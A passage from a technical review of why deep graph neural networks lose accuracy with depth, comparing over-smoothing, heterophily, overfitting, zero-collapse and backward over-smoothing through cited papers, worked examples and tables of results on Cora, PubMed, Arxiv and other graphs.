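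Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025), in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks*, found an even more favourable result for depth. Their network has one trained layer and any number of averaging rounds, as SGC does, but it first subtracts the average link density from the graph and adds a multiple of each node's previous vector in every round (a residual connection). They compared it with the Bayes-optimal accuracy, the best that any method could reach even if it knew how the data had been generated. One round fell far short of this optimum, and two and three rounds narrowed the gap. With well-tuned residual connections, accuracy kept rising with depth, and with infinitely many rounds it came close to the optimum. Without them, the network over-smoothed.

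Even with infinitely many rounds, the network gets most of its information from nearby nodes. Duranthon and Zdeborová strengthen the residual connections in proportion to the depth, so each round changes the vectors less. In the limit, the part of the result that comes from k steps along the links has weight tᵏ/k!, where t is a constant they tune. With t = 2, for example, the weight for ten steps is about 0.0003.

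The block model is also an easy case for this correction, because the division into classes is the only pattern it contains besides the shared one. Real graphs contain other patterns, and in Cora the ones that fade most slowly come from groups of papers with few links to the rest. These groups need not match the seven classes, so removing the shared pattern could leave the network with features that separate the groups instead of the classes.

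### Evidence from other models and real graphs

In *Not too little, not too much*, Keriven (2022) proved, for a different random graph, that some smoothing helps before too much hurts. Each node has a position in a hidden space, and nodes with closer positions have stronger links. The features include only some of the hidden coordinates. In the classification example, the nodes form two clouds, one per class, centred at μ and −μ. If the clouds are far apart, nearly all of a node's strong links go to its own cloud, so one round of averaging moves it halfway towards the centre of that cloud. The centres barely move, but the spread of each cloud halves, and it halves again in the next round. The clouds shrink before they merge, although the weak links between them eventually pull all the nodes to one value.

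Keriven's proof shows that the best number of rounds is finite and at least one, but it gives no formula for it in classification. It also assumes that the clouds are far apart and that the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of hidden dimensions. The pattern does appear in real data. When Keriven averaged the features of Cora and CiteSeer, papers with the same label had clustered after ten rounds, and after 500 all papers had collapsed to a single point.

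Chen, Lin and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler measure in *Measuring and Relieving the Over-smoothing Problem for Graph Neural Networks* (2019). Their information-to-noise ratio is the share of nodes within L hops that have the same class as the central node. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, it fell steadily as L increased. They concluded that distant nodes bring in too much noise and that this causes over-smoothing. Kormann and colleagues likewise suspect that uninformative receptive fields make deep networks worse on real data.

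However, another hop can help even when the ratio falls. In the 1,000-node example, the ratio falls from 80% within one hop to about 69% within two and 62% within three, while the best possible accuracy rises from 68% to 96%. The ratio measures mixing but not denoising. A neighbourhood of 910 nodes that is 62% same-class can be a better guide than ten neighbours that are 80% same-class, because much more of the noise cancels across 910 nodes' features.

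Chen, Lin and colleagues' tests with a fixed depth are more informative. Among the nodes of a single two-layer network on Cora, those with a higher ratio were generally classified more accurately. The researchers also used the true labels to delete links between classes in the Cora graph or add links within them. Accuracy rose for GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and ChebGCN (an earlier relative of the GCN). This method is impossible in practice because it requires the labels that the model is supposed to predict, so they also tried editing the graph according to a model's own predictions, which improved accuracy in most cases. These tests are good evidence that neighbours from other classes do harm, but weaker evidence about distance, since the edits change a node's direct neighbours as well as its distant ones.

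### When heterophily makes the trade worse

In the block model, heterophily hurts most when it is moderate. Let h be the share of a node's neighbours that have its own class, and m the number of neighbours. With two classes, one round multiplies the gap by |2h − 1| and divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m. The first hop therefore helps only if

|2h − 1| × √m > 1

With ten neighbours per node, averaging helps separate two classes only if h, the share of neighbours in the node's own class, is above 0.66 or below 0.34. At h = 0.6, the gap between the classes shrinks to a fifth while the noise falls only to about a third, so the network should ignore the graph. At h = 0.5, the gap disappears after one round. More neighbours help because they cancel more noise without shrinking the gap further. With 100 neighbours, averaging is harmful only when h is between 0.45 and 0.55. *Understanding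 Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) similarly finds that, in graphs with many classes, classes with similar but not identical neighbours can still become easier to separate if the average number of neighbours is large.

Strong heterophily can be as useful as strong homophily. If only two of a node's ten neighbours share its class, each round multiplies the gap between the classes by −0.6 instead of 0.6. The classes swap sides every round, but the distance between them is the same as in the table, and a trained classifier learns which side each class is on. A GCN benefits less because it links each node to itself, so the node's own value partly offsets those of its neighbours. The factor becomes (1 + 2 − 8)/11 = −0.45, compared with (1 + 8 − 2)/11 = 0.64 in the homophilic graph.

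Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025), in *Limits of message passing for node classification*, call the difficult middle range the "mid-homophily pitfall". They proved that the best graphs for message passing consist of separate clusters, each containing either one class or two classes with links only between them. If two nodes are each ℓ hops from a third, a path of 2ℓ hops joins them through it. Their class signals add up at the third node if they share a class, and interfere if they don't. In a two-class cluster of this kind, every path of even length ends in the class where it started, so the signals always add up.

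For SGC, Rubin and colleagues turned this into an exact condition for each node. They split the noise in the features into a part that is independent for each node, with share ρ, and a part common to the whole graph. Message passing improves the signal-to-noise ratio at a node only if

C > ρS + (1 − ρ)T

T is the sum of the products of the weights over all pairs of source nodes, C is the same sum over only the pairs with the same class, and S is the sum over only each source node paired with itself. For example, a node with two neighbours, each with weight 1/2, has T = 1 and S = 1/2. If the neighbours belong to different classes, C is also 1/2, and the condition fails for any ρ below 1. If they share a class, C is 1, and the condition holds for any ρ above 0. For 80% to 90% of nodes, the condition correctly predicted whether a GCN would classify them better than a network without the graph.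 The condition also implies that averaging cannot help if all the noise is common to the whole graph, because C can never be larger than T.

With more than two classes, strong heterophily is less helpful, because knowing that a neighbour has a different class no longer tells the network which class the node has. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sign is Not a Remedy*, studied a popular fix, which gives messages between nodes of different classes a negative weight so that they push the vectors apart. They assumed the ideal case, in which every sign is correct. With C classes of equal size, each round multiplies the gap between two class means by

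(p + q) / (p + (C − 1)q)

With two classes, each round of signed message passing multiplies the gap between classes by 1, so the gap never shrinks. In the paper's simulation with three classes, the probability of an edge was 0.003 within a class and 0.01 between any two classes. This gives a factor of 0.57 per round, which leaves 6% of the gap after five rounds. The gap shrinks because two negative signs make a positive one. If node A differs from B, and B differs from C, the signs pull A towards C, which is right with two classes but can be wrong with three. Signs still help, since plain averaging on the same graph would multiply the gap by −0.007/0.023 = −0.30 per round.

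Heterophily does little harm in a graph with many classes if each class has its own characteristic neighbours. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) finds that a GCN can do well whenever nodes with the same label have similar neighbourhoods, even if few of those neighbours share the label. For example, if papers on statistics mostly cite mathematics and papers on genetics mostly cite chemistry, one round of averaging makes the two subjects easier to tell apart. If papers on ecology also mostly cite chemistry, the same round makes genetics and ecology harder to tell apart. *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* calls a pattern with both effects mixed.

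The edges can even carry all the information about a node's class. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica give an example in which every edge joins nodes of different classes and all the nodes have identical features, but the two classes differ in their number of neighbours. One layer that sums the neighbours' vectors classifies every node correctly, whereas averaging them would leave all the nodes identical.

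In Keriven's hidden-space model, heterophily can make even one round of averaging harmful. The label is a number that depends on one of two hidden directions, and the observed feature combines both equally. Averaging shrinks the variance faster along directions where the nodes vary less. If the variance is 2 along the direction that determines the label and 0.5 along the other, one round reduces these to 0.89 and 0.056, and the useful share of the variance rises from 80% to 94%. But if the useful direction has variance 0.5 and the other has 1, one round reduces them to 0.056 and 0.25, and the useful share falls from 33% to 18%. In this second case, strongly linked nodes often have very different labels, and every round of averaging makes the predictions worse.

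## The view that the trained layers fail, through overfitting or lost gradients

Each layer of a plain GCN adds a weight matrix as well as a hop. Over-smoothing and noise from distant neighbours are explanations of what the hop does. Other researchers blame the weight matrices, for nearly opposite reasons. Some think deep GCNs overfit, learning their training nodes well but failing on new ones. Others think deep GCNs hardly learn at all, because the error signal that should adjust their weights gets lost on its way back through the layers. The two groups therefore disagree about whether a deep GCN fits its training data, which is easy to measure.

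### Deep GCNs that fit their training data

Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi (2021), in *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained GCNs of different depths on Cora. All of them reached high training accuracy, but the deeper ones needed more training steps and were less accurate on held-out papers. To get this result, they removed dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both can lower training accuracy, but they are usually used to prevent overfitting, so removing them made overfitting more likely than in ordinary use.

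Cong and colleagues argue that over-smoothing cannot explain the decline, because it would lower training accuracy too. High training accuracy does rule out identical node vectors, but trained weights can still separate nearly identical ones, perhaps by using differences that come from noise and do not carry over to new nodes.

They also measured the distances between node vectors after scaling the whole table of vectors to a fixed size. The distances shrank with depth under averaging alone, but grew again beyond a certain depth when weights and activations were included. They then computed the distance used in Oono and Suzuki's theorem, which fell with depth in untrained GCNs and rose with depth after 500 training steps. That distance depends on the length of the vectors, so larger weights alone could raise it.

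Weights of the usual size are too large for that theorem to apply. The largest singular value s of a large square matrix with standard random starting values is about 2. This is far above the theorem's limit for Cora, and s usually increases during training.

Cong and colleagues also proved that depth makes a GCN more expressive. If every node has at least d neighbours, an L-layer GCN can distinguish at least 2(d − 1)^(L−1) different neighbourhoods. With d = 4, this lower bound is 6 for two layers and 162 for five. Two neighbourhoods count as distinguished if their outputs differ at all.

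A network that can distinguish more neighbourhoods can also fit more arbitrary labels. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact form of this link for networks that classify whole graphs with yes-or-no features. The largest set of graphs that a wide enough L-layer network can label in every possible way contains as many graphs as L rounds of message passing can tell apart. The ability that lets a deep GCN fit its training nodes therefore also gives it more ways to overfit them.

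### Why longer training could widen the gap

Deep GCNs need more training steps partly because their gradients are noisy, which forces the training algorithm to take smaller steps. Cong and colleagues think these extra steps cause much of the poor test performance, and they base their argument on uniform stability.

A training procedure is ε-uniformly stable if swapping any one labelled node with any one test node and retraining the network never changes its output on any node by more than ε. A very stable procedure cannot have memorised any single labelled node, so its error on the test nodes should be close to its error on the training nodes. This is also a kind of robustness, but to the choice of labelled nodes rather than to errors in the graph.

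With m labelled nodes, u test nodes and Q = mu/(m + u), the test error is at most the sum of the training loss, a term proportional to ε√Q, and a term that shrinks as Q grows. For Cora with the usual 140 labels and all other papers as test nodes, √Q is about 11.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if ε is well below 1/11.5, or about 0.09.

For a network trained by gradient descent for T steps, Cong and colleagues proved that

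ε = (2ηρG/m) × [1 + (1 + ηK) + (1 + ηK)² + … + (1 + ηK)^(T−1)]

where η is the learning rate, ρ is the most that the output can change when the weights change by one unit, G is the largest possible gradient, and K is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. In every step, the swapped node can push the weights of the two networks a little further apart. The step also multiplies the distance already between them by up to 1 + ηK. With η = 0.01 and K = 1, the sum in brackets is about 170 after 100 steps and 14,400 after 500. Five times as much training makes the bound 84 times as large.

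Depth enters through ρ, G and K. For a GCN, ρ and G grow like C to the power L, where L is the number of layers and

C = max(1, √d × B)

Here d is the largest number of neighbours of any node, and B is the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector. K grows even faster, roughly like L × C^(2L). In this account, depth does harm by increasing these factors and by requiring more steps.

The table gives the number that replaces C in other models, for a graph with d = 100 and illustrative settings of B = 1.5, α = 0.1 and β = 0.1. ResGCN is a GCN with ordinary residual connections, and DGCN is Cong and colleagues' own model.

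| Model | Number raised to the power L | Its value here |
|---|---|---|
| APPNP | (1 − α)√d | 9 |
| GCNII | (1 − α)√d × (βB + 1 − β) | 9.45 |
| DGCN | √d | 10 |
| GCN | √d × B | 15 |
| ResGCN | 1 + √d × B | 16 |

B drops out for APPNP and DGCN because neither model multiplies weight matrices together, so large weights do not compound with depth. GCNII does multiply them, but a small β keeps each one close to the identity matrix, so B adds little. Cong and colleagues write that APPNP's gap changes little with depth. But their formula gives this result only if (1 − α)√d is below 1, which for d = 100 would require α above 0.9. At the usual α of 0.1, APPNP's bound also grows exponentially with depth.

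### How loose these bounds are

With eight layers and the settings in the table, C^L is about 2.6 billion for a GCN. A limit this large on an error rate gives no information about the actual gap.

Much of the excess comes from d. Suppose a hub has 99 neighbours that have no other links. GCN averaging gives each of them a weight of 1/√(100 × 2) = 0.071. These weights add up to 7, so one round can make the hub's vector seven times as long as its neighbours' vectors. The bound assumes that similar growth can happen in every layer, but any number of averaging rounds can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most √d in total, because a node with many neighbours sends weak messages. Including the weights, the limit after L layers is √d × B^L. In the eight-layer example, that is about 256 instead of 2.6 billion. The length of the vectors is only one of the quantities that determine ε, but Cong and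 colleagues use the same worst case for the others.

Vasileiou and colleagues call one large family of generalisation bounds "inherently pessimistic". These bounds hold for every model that a training procedure might choose from a class, so the worst model determines the bound, although real training rarely chooses it. Stability bounds were meant to avoid this by following the training procedure itself. Cong and colleagues' stability bound does follow it, but still depends on the worst case through d and B.

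Other bounds in the survey also get worse with depth. One for GCNs that classify whole graphs contains the factor √(d^(L−1)/N), where N is the number of training graphs. With d = 100, going from two layers to eight would take 10¹² times as many graphs to keep this factor the same. The survey also covers a stability analysis by Zhou and Wang, who found that the bound for node classification tends to grow with the number of layers and offered this as an explanation for why deep GCNs test poorly. All of these are upper limits, though, which can rise while the generalization gap itself stays the same.

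Some recent bounds are much tighter. Vasileiou and colleagues describe one approach that groups similar graphs, and its bounds came close to the real test error on several datasets. It applies only to networks that classify whole graphs of a limited size, so it does not cover classifying the nodes of a single citation network. The case that deep GCNs overfit therefore rests mainly on experiments.

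### Gaps and accuracy in experiments

Cong and colleagues tested their ranking of the models on random graphs from the contextual stochastic block model. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two equal classes, with about five neighbours and 1,000 features per node. They trained on 75% of the nodes and repeated the experiment 20 times with different signal strengths. At the same number of training steps, APPNP had the smallest gap between training and test performance, followed by GCNII, GCN and ResGCN, the same order as in their bounds.

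The experiment is good evidence that chains of weight matrices widen the gap, because the models without them, or with restrained ones, had the smallest gaps. Overfitting is also easy in this setting, because with 1,000 features and 750 training nodes, even a linear classifier on the raw features could fit any labels.

Cong and colleagues also reinterpret some remedies for over-smoothing. PairNorm, for example, rescales the vectors in each layer to keep the total distance between nodes constant. In their tests, it lowered training accuracy but narrowed the generalisation gap. A method that restored lost information should have done the opposite, so they think PairNorm works by limiting overfitting.

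Their own model, DGCN, keeps many weight matrices without multiplying them together:

Z = Σ αₗ ÂˡX(βₗWₗ + (1 − βₗ)I), summed over l = 1, …, L

For each reach l, DGCN averages the features l times and multiplies the result by a single matrix Wₗ. It then sums these products over all reaches, weighted by αₗ. The model learns αₗ and βₗ along with the matrices, so it can adjust how much it relies on distant nodes. In effect, DGCN is a weighted sum of SGC models with reaches from one hop to L hops.

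They compared the models on three large graphs from the Open Graph Benchmark, a standard collection of test datasets. Products links items that shoppers buy together, Proteins links associated proteins, and Arxiv is a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers. The scores are F1 scores in percent.

| Model | Products | Proteins | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.39 | 71.66 | 71.56 |
| ResGCN | 75.53 | 74.50 | 72.56 |
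| APPNP | 66.35 | 71.78 | 68.02 |
| GCNII | 71.93 | 75.60 | 72.57 |
| DGCN | 76.09 | 75.45 | 72.63 |

APPNP had the smallest gap on the random graphs, but here it was behind GCN by 9 points on Products and 3.5 points on Arxiv. Cong and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. APPNP uses the same weights for every hop, which keeps the gap small but leaves a high training error. GCNII also underfitted on Products with its default settings. ResGCN had the largest gap on the random graphs but still beat GCN on all three datasets, by almost 3 points on Proteins.

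A small gap is therefore a poor predictor of which model will be most accurate, especially on graphs with tens of thousands of labelled nodes, where overfitting is less of a risk than on Cora. DGCN clearly beats GCNII only on Products. On the other two graphs, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The table also does not measure the effect of depth, because each score comes from the best depth that Cong and colleagues tried for that model. Limited memory kept them to at most 16 layers on Arxiv, eight on Proteins and four on Products.

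### Fitting edges that carry no information

Ordinary overfitting gets better with more data. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, found a related failure that need not. They studied networks with separate weights for a node and for its neighbours:

h′ᵢ = σ(W₁hᵢ + W₂ × (the sum of hⱼ over i's neighbours) + b)

Such a network can ignore the graph by setting W₂ to zero. A GCN cannot, because it uses the same weights for both.

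In the simplest test, each example is a graph of 20 nodes with random features. The label depends only on the sum of the features, and the edges are random, so the best strategy is to ignore them. A one-layer network got 94.5% of the labels right, and the same network trained without the edges got 97.5% right. The network with edges could have represented the better solution, but training did not find it.

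Some real data show the same pattern. On Enzymes, where the task is to sort enzymes into six types, a network that ignored the edges got 64.2% right and one that used them got 58.2%. On D&D, another protein dataset, the figures were 77.5% and 72.5%. But on NCI1, where the task is to predict whether a compound affects tumour growth, using the edges raised accuracy from 72.8% to 76.5%. A researcher who does not know whether the edges are informative can train both kinds of network and compare them, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend.

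They explain the failure by the kind of solution that gradient descent reaches. For simple networks without activations, training ends up with the smallest weights that separate the classes. Suppose every node in the training graphs has five neighbours, and the network has to count each node's features 26 times. It could give a node's own features a weight of 26 and its neighbours' features a weight of 0, and the squared weights would sum to 676. It could instead use weights of 1 and 5. Each node's features also reach its five neighbours, so they would count 1 + 5 × 5 = 26 times, but the squared weights would sum to only 26. Training therefore ends up with the second solution, which relies on the edges.

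The two solutions give identical answers on the training graphs but different answers on graphs with a different structure. In a star of 20 nodes, with one hub linked to all the others, a network with the weights of 1 and 5 counts the hub 96 times and every other node 6 times, although it should count them all equally. A network trained on graphs with five neighbours per node was 100% accurate on graphs with 10 or 15 neighbours per node, but 75.9% accurate on stars. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that, for some pairs of training and test graphs, the error is at least 25% even with infinite training data.

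This failure appears in a network with one layer, so depth did not cause it. Depth could make it worse, because each new layer adds another set of neighbour weights that nothing in training drives to zero, and the proof that training favours them extends to several layers. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues did not compare depths, so this remains a conjecture. As a remedy, they added edges between poorly connected nodes, marked to distinguish them from the original ones, so that nodes had more similar numbers of neighbours. This improved all four architectures they tried on all 11 datasets. On Enzymes it raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.0%, still below the result without edges.

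### Vectors that shrink to zero

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, think that deep GCNs fail because of vanishing gradients, a problem that affects all deep networks and has well-known solutions. Their main experiment separates the three steps of a GCN layer. They built untrained 128-layer GCNs and GATs, removed some of the steps, and tracked three measures of how similar the node vectors were.

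The measures fell exponentially with depth in the complete network. They fell at a similar rate in the network without averaging, even though that network does not use the graph. Removing the activation made the decline much slower, whether or not the weights were kept. The pattern was the same on Cora, Chameleon (a network of Wikipedia pages) and eight other graphs.

The explanation is zero-collapse, in which the numbers in the vectors shrink to zero. This happened within the first few layers, and all three measures are zero when every vector is zero. The cause is how researchers set the starting weights. GNNs usually use Glorot initialisation, which draws the entries of an n × n matrix with variance 1/n, so that multiplying by the matrix leaves a vector's length unchanged on average. But the ReLU activation then sets the negative numbers, about half of them, to zero, which halves the squared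 length. After ten layers the squared length is about a thousandth of its starting value, and after 128 layers the length has fallen by a factor of 2⁶⁴, before counting any effect of averaging.

He initialisation doubles the variance to 2/n to make up for the ReLU. When Park and colleagues used it, the measures fell much more slowly. They point out that PyTorch Geometric, a popular GNN library, uses Glorot initialisation by default, and many papers on over-smoothing use it too.

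The network can't easily learn larger weights to offset this shrinking, because the error signal shrinks too. To adjust a weight matrix, training passes the output errors back through all the later layers. Each of these layers multiplies the errors by its weights and sets them to zero wherever its ReLU output zero. With Glorot weights, the error signal also loses about half its squared length per layer, so the early layers of a very deep network receive almost no correction.

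The experiment is convincing evidence that a falling curve in an untrained network need not come from averaging, but much weaker evidence that averaging is harmless. The three measures fall whenever the vectors get shorter, so they don't distinguish zero-collapse from the collapse onto a single line that Zhang and colleagues found in trained GCNs. Park and colleagues did not train the 128-layer networks because they consider plain networks of that depth impossible to train.

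### Starting from identical features

Park and colleagues also tested whether a network can recover once its node vectors are the same. They gave every node the features of the first node, kept the true labels, and trained GCNs, GATs and ordinary networks on five datasets. The GCNs reached at least 91.3% of the accuracy they had with the real features, and exceeded it on Chameleon. The GATs and the ordinary networks failed. Park and colleagues conclude that GCNs can escape over-smoothing.

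The GCN succeeds because its averaging weights do not add up to one. If all four papers in the chain start with the value 1, one round of averaging gives 0.908 to the papers at the ends and 1.075 to the two in the middle. The values now depend on how many neighbours each paper has, and further layers can use this to recognise where in the graph a node sits. In a GAT, the weights do add up to one, so identical vectors stay identical.

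But the test started from identical vectors, which are the over-smoothed state of a GAT and not of a GCN, as Park and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper. A plain GCN that starts from its own over-smoothed state, the √(dᵢ + 1) pattern, stays in it, because averaging, weights and ReLU all preserve the pattern. Bias terms or normalisation could break the pattern, but the test did not start from it. The result is better evidence that a GCN can classify nodes from the links alone than that it can recover from its own kind of over-smoothing.

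### Networks with a thousand layers

If the problem is vanishing gradients, the standard solutions should work. Residual connections let gradients bypass the weights and activations. Batch normalisation rescales each feature within a layer to keep the values from shrinking or exploding. Park and colleagues trained GCNs with neither, either or both on eight datasets, at depths from one to 1,024 layers. They used no dropout or weight decay, and memory limits capped the depth at 64 layers on the Arxiv graph and 512 on another.

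Plain GCNs got worse with depth. Each remedy helped, and using both kept test accuracy about the same up to 1,024 layers. The combination was also steadier than DropEdge, PairNorm and SkipNode, which lets some nodes skip message passing in some layers.

This shows only that depth need not ruin a GCN. Park and colleagues acknowledge that many datasets still gave their best results at shallow depths. The exceptions were Squirrel and Chameleon, two heterophilic graphs, and Arxiv, the largest graph in the experiment. A residual connection lets a layer pass on its input almost unchanged, so a network with 1,024 layers could stay accurate by using only a few of them. Depth did help when Park and colleagues gave every node in Cora and PubMed the same features. The network then had to get all its information from the links, and a deeper network presumably got more because it reached more of the graph.

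### Errors that cancel on the way back

Park and colleagues treat the failure as one that any deep network would have. Keriven (2025), in *Backward Oversmoothing*, argues that averaging also causes a training problem specific to GNNs. When training passes errors back through the network, each layer averages them over neighbouring nodes, just as it averages the vectors on the way forward. After enough layers, the errors are over-smoothed too.

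The chain of four papers shows why this stops the network from learning. Suppose the target values are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the network is so deep that all four papers have the same vector and therefore the same output. The best single output is 0, which the last layer learns quickly. The errors are then −1, −1, 1 and 1. To adjust the last layer, training multiplies each paper's error by its vector and adds the results. Because the vectors are the same, the errors cancel and the correction is zero.

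The vectors still differ in the early layers, but the errors have become small. If we ignore the weights and activations, ten layers of averaging reduce the errors to −0.047, −0.032, 0.032 and 0.047. The network therefore stops learning with an output of 0 for every paper, so it can't tell the two subjects apart.

Keriven proved that in sufficiently deep plain GNNs whose weights are not too large, the gradients of all the layers are close to zero as soon as the last layer is trained, even if the loss is high. In a regression task with targets that average to zero, the loss can stay near half the variance of the targets, which is the loss from always predicting zero.

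Keriven distinguishes this from ordinary vanishing gradients. In one example, the errors are completely smoothed, yet the gradient has size 1 in every layer. In another, the last layer of an ordinary deep network is fully trained, but an earlier layer still has a gradient of size 1 and can keep learning. This second situation cannot occur in a deep plain GNN that meets the theorem's conditions.

The theorem's conditions are strict, as they were for Oono and Suzuki. It requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. For Cora, whose second-largest eigenvalue is 0.971 in Keriven's version of the graph, it covers regression only if no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than about 0.6%. Larger weights could in principle let a network avoid over-smoothing, but the gradients that would enlarge them are close to zero, which is Keriven's explanation of why trained GNNs rarely learn to avoid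 it. The effect also builds up slowly on sparse graphs. With weights of size one, the upper bound on the gradients halves about every 47 layers on Cora, compared with every five layers on a dense random graph. Vanishing gradients of this kind therefore cannot account for the decline of GCNs on Cora within the first ten layers.

Keriven's experiments are consistent with this. The networks had 100 layers on most graphs, and their weights started close to the identity matrix. This keeps the vectors from shrinking much, so zero-collapse is an unlikely cause. On WikiCS (a network of Wikipedia articles) and two random graphs, the deep GNNs quickly got stuck at a higher loss than ordinary networks of the same depth. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed the difference was less clear. Residual connections largely prevented smoothing in both directions, but the loss still levelled off above that of the ordinary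 networks.

### Whether deep networks fit their training data

The experiments on this question give contradictory answers, partly because their set-ups differ in ways that affect training.

| Experiment | Networks and training | Fit to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | GCNs on Cora, without dropout or weight decay, trained until they fit | High accuracy at every depth |
| Sun | Plain GCNs on Cora with two to six layers | Accuracy falls with depth |
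| Keriven | Mostly 100-layer GNNs, every node labelled, squared error | High loss, clearest on dense graphs |

The overfitting explanation holds for moderately deep networks trained with few labels, no regularisation and enough steps. With so few labels, a network can fit its training nodes using whatever small differences remain between the node vectors. Removing weight decay also lets the weights grow, which counteracts both zero-collapse and over-smoothing. In this setting, a deep GCN has high training accuracy, but its test accuracy suffers.

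The lost-gradient account fits very deep plain networks, and shallower ones if their starting weights are too small or their training is too short. It applies more strongly when the network has many labels to fit. Keriven labelled every node, so the network could not succeed by separating a small sample, and used squared error because the last layer then gets stuck sooner. Weight decay also makes lost gradients more likely because it keeps the weights small.

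The same network can support either account, depending on when training stops. Cong and colleagues' deep GCNs needed more steps than shallow ones to fit Cora. If all depths had been stopped after the same small number of steps, the deep networks would have had poor training accuracy and appeared unable to learn. After more steps, they would have looked overfitted. Test accuracy alone, whether measured after a fixed number of steps or with early stopping, cannot distinguish overfitting from a failure to train. Park and colleagues' comparison of depths has this weakness because it reports test accuracy with early stopping.

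Residual connections work well against lost gradients, but the ordinary kind also widened the generalisation gap in Cong and colleagues' analysis and on their random graphs. They improve test accuracy when the gain in training outweighs the wider gap, as it did on the three Open Graph Benchmark datasets.

On small citation graphs, a GCN that trains well at 1,024 layers usually does no better than a shallow one, so training failure can't fully explain why shallow networks do best. Overfitting or the extra hops could also contribute, and these experiments can't separate the two because every layer added to a trained GCN also added a hop.

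## Whether the extra hops or the extra trained layers do the damage

The numbers of hops and trained layers in a plain GCN increase together, so its falling accuracy cannot show which of them causes the damage. *Understanding and Resolving Performance Degradation in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out that Oono and Suzuki's theorem cannot show this either, because it leaves open whether the weights do harm on their own. Separating the two effects requires changing one number while holding the other fixed, which gives four combinations of few or many hops with few or many trained layers.

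| Design | Example | If extra hops do the damage | If extra trained layers do the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few hops, few trained layers | Two-layer GCN | Works | Works |
| Many hops, few trained layers | SGC, APPNP | Fails | Works |
| Few hops, many trained layers | Deep network on a small neighbourhood | Works | Fails |
| Many hops, many trained layers | Deep GCN | Fails | Fails |

Measuring how alike the node vectors are at each depth also helps narrow down the cause. Over-smoothing should lower accuracy at the depth where the vectors become alike, whereas noise from distant neighbours can lower it sooner. Training accuracy, as before, distinguishes overfitting from lost gradients.

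### Many hops and many trained layers

Kormann and colleagues trained GCNs with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on seven node-classification datasets. They retuned the vector size and dropout rate at each depth, so the deep networks did not have to use settings chosen for shallow ones. Four of the datasets are citation networks. In Photo and Computers, edges link Amazon products that shoppers often buy together. In Roman-Empire, a heterophilic graph, the nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, and edges link words that are consecutive or grammatically dependent.

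They compared the GCN with PairNorm, GCNII and gradient gating. Gradient gating learns a rate for each number in a node's vector, which controls how far each layer can change that number. The table gives the accuracy of the GCN and GCNII in percent.

| Dataset | GCN, 2 layers | GCN, 8 layers | GCN, 64 layers | GCNII, 2 layers | GCNII, best depth | GCNII, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 (2 and 64) | 76.3 |
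| CiteSeer | 75.5 | 73.5 | 18.1 | 76.0 | 77.6 (64) | 77.6 |
| PubMed | 87.7 | 83.0 | 40.5 | 88.3 | 88.6 (64) | 88.6 |
| Arxiv | 55.7 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 58.2 | 58.5 (4) | 56.2 |
| Photo | 86.0 | 48.6 | 25.9 | 86.9 | 86.9 (2) | 85.1 |
| Computers | 77.7 | 54.4 | 10.7 | 81.5 | 81.5 (2) | 81.2 |
| Roman-Empire | 41.5 | 18.7 | 14.6 | 56.9 | 65.1 (4) | 58.0 |

PairNorm slowed the decline on most graphs. On PubMed it was still at 80.2% with 64 layers, but on Cora it started at 69.6%, well below the plain GCN, and fell to 38.5%. Gradient gating was fairly steady on most graphs, but on PubMed it fell from 87.6% to 63.2%, and results varied widely between runs.

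Kormann and colleagues conclude that over-smoothing has little practical importance, because preventing it rarely makes a deep network better than a shallow one. Their finding is good evidence about why working deep networks don't gain from their depth, but much weaker evidence about why plain GCNs collapse. GCNII prevents that collapse, but it limits the effects of extra hops and extra trained layers together.

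The Cora results suggest a training failure. With 16 or more layers, the GCN scored 31.9% in every run, as it would if it put every test paper in the same class. With eight layers, it averaged 36.0% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points. Nine runs at 31.9% and one at 73% would produce almost exactly these figures. If that is what happened, an eight-layer GCN can nearly match the four-layer GCN's 74.3%, but rarely does with these training settings.

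Other researchers' eight-layer GCNs did far better on Cora. *Deep Graph Neural Networks via Posteriori-Sampling-based Node-Adaptive Residual Module* (2023) reports 77.3%, and *Towards Deeper GCNs* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.3%. All three networks reach eight hops, so the number of hops cannot explain a 41-point difference. The training settings could explain it, because Kormann and colleagues stopped training on Cora after 30 epochs without improvement, or after 500 epochs at most, and Cong and colleagues had found that deep GCNs need more training steps than shallow ones.

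Undertraining may also affect the Arxiv results. Kormann and colleagues' two-layer GCN got 55.7%, but *Scalable Message Passing Neural Networks* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2024) lists 71.7% for a GCN on the same dataset and 55.5% for a network that ignores the citations.

### Many hops, few trained layers

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Graph Neural Networks*, increased the reach of SGC on PubMed from one hop to ten. Their smoothness measure combines how close a node's averaged features are to its original ones with how far they are from the over-smoothed limit. This measure fell by more than 60%, but accuracy fell by less than 1%.

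The same group compared its results with GCNs more directly, and repeated the comparison in *Model Degradation Hinders Deep Graph Neural Networks* (2022). They built a GCN that averages twice in every layer, so it has two hops per trained layer. On PubMed, its accuracy was similar to that of a plain GCN with the same number of trained layers, from one layer to eight. At eight trained layers, the plain GCN had 8 hops and the other had 16, and the extra hops only began to matter beyond that depth. They also built a GCN with just two trained layers and divided all the hops between them. Its accuracy fell slightly as the hops increased, while that of the plain GCN fell sharply.

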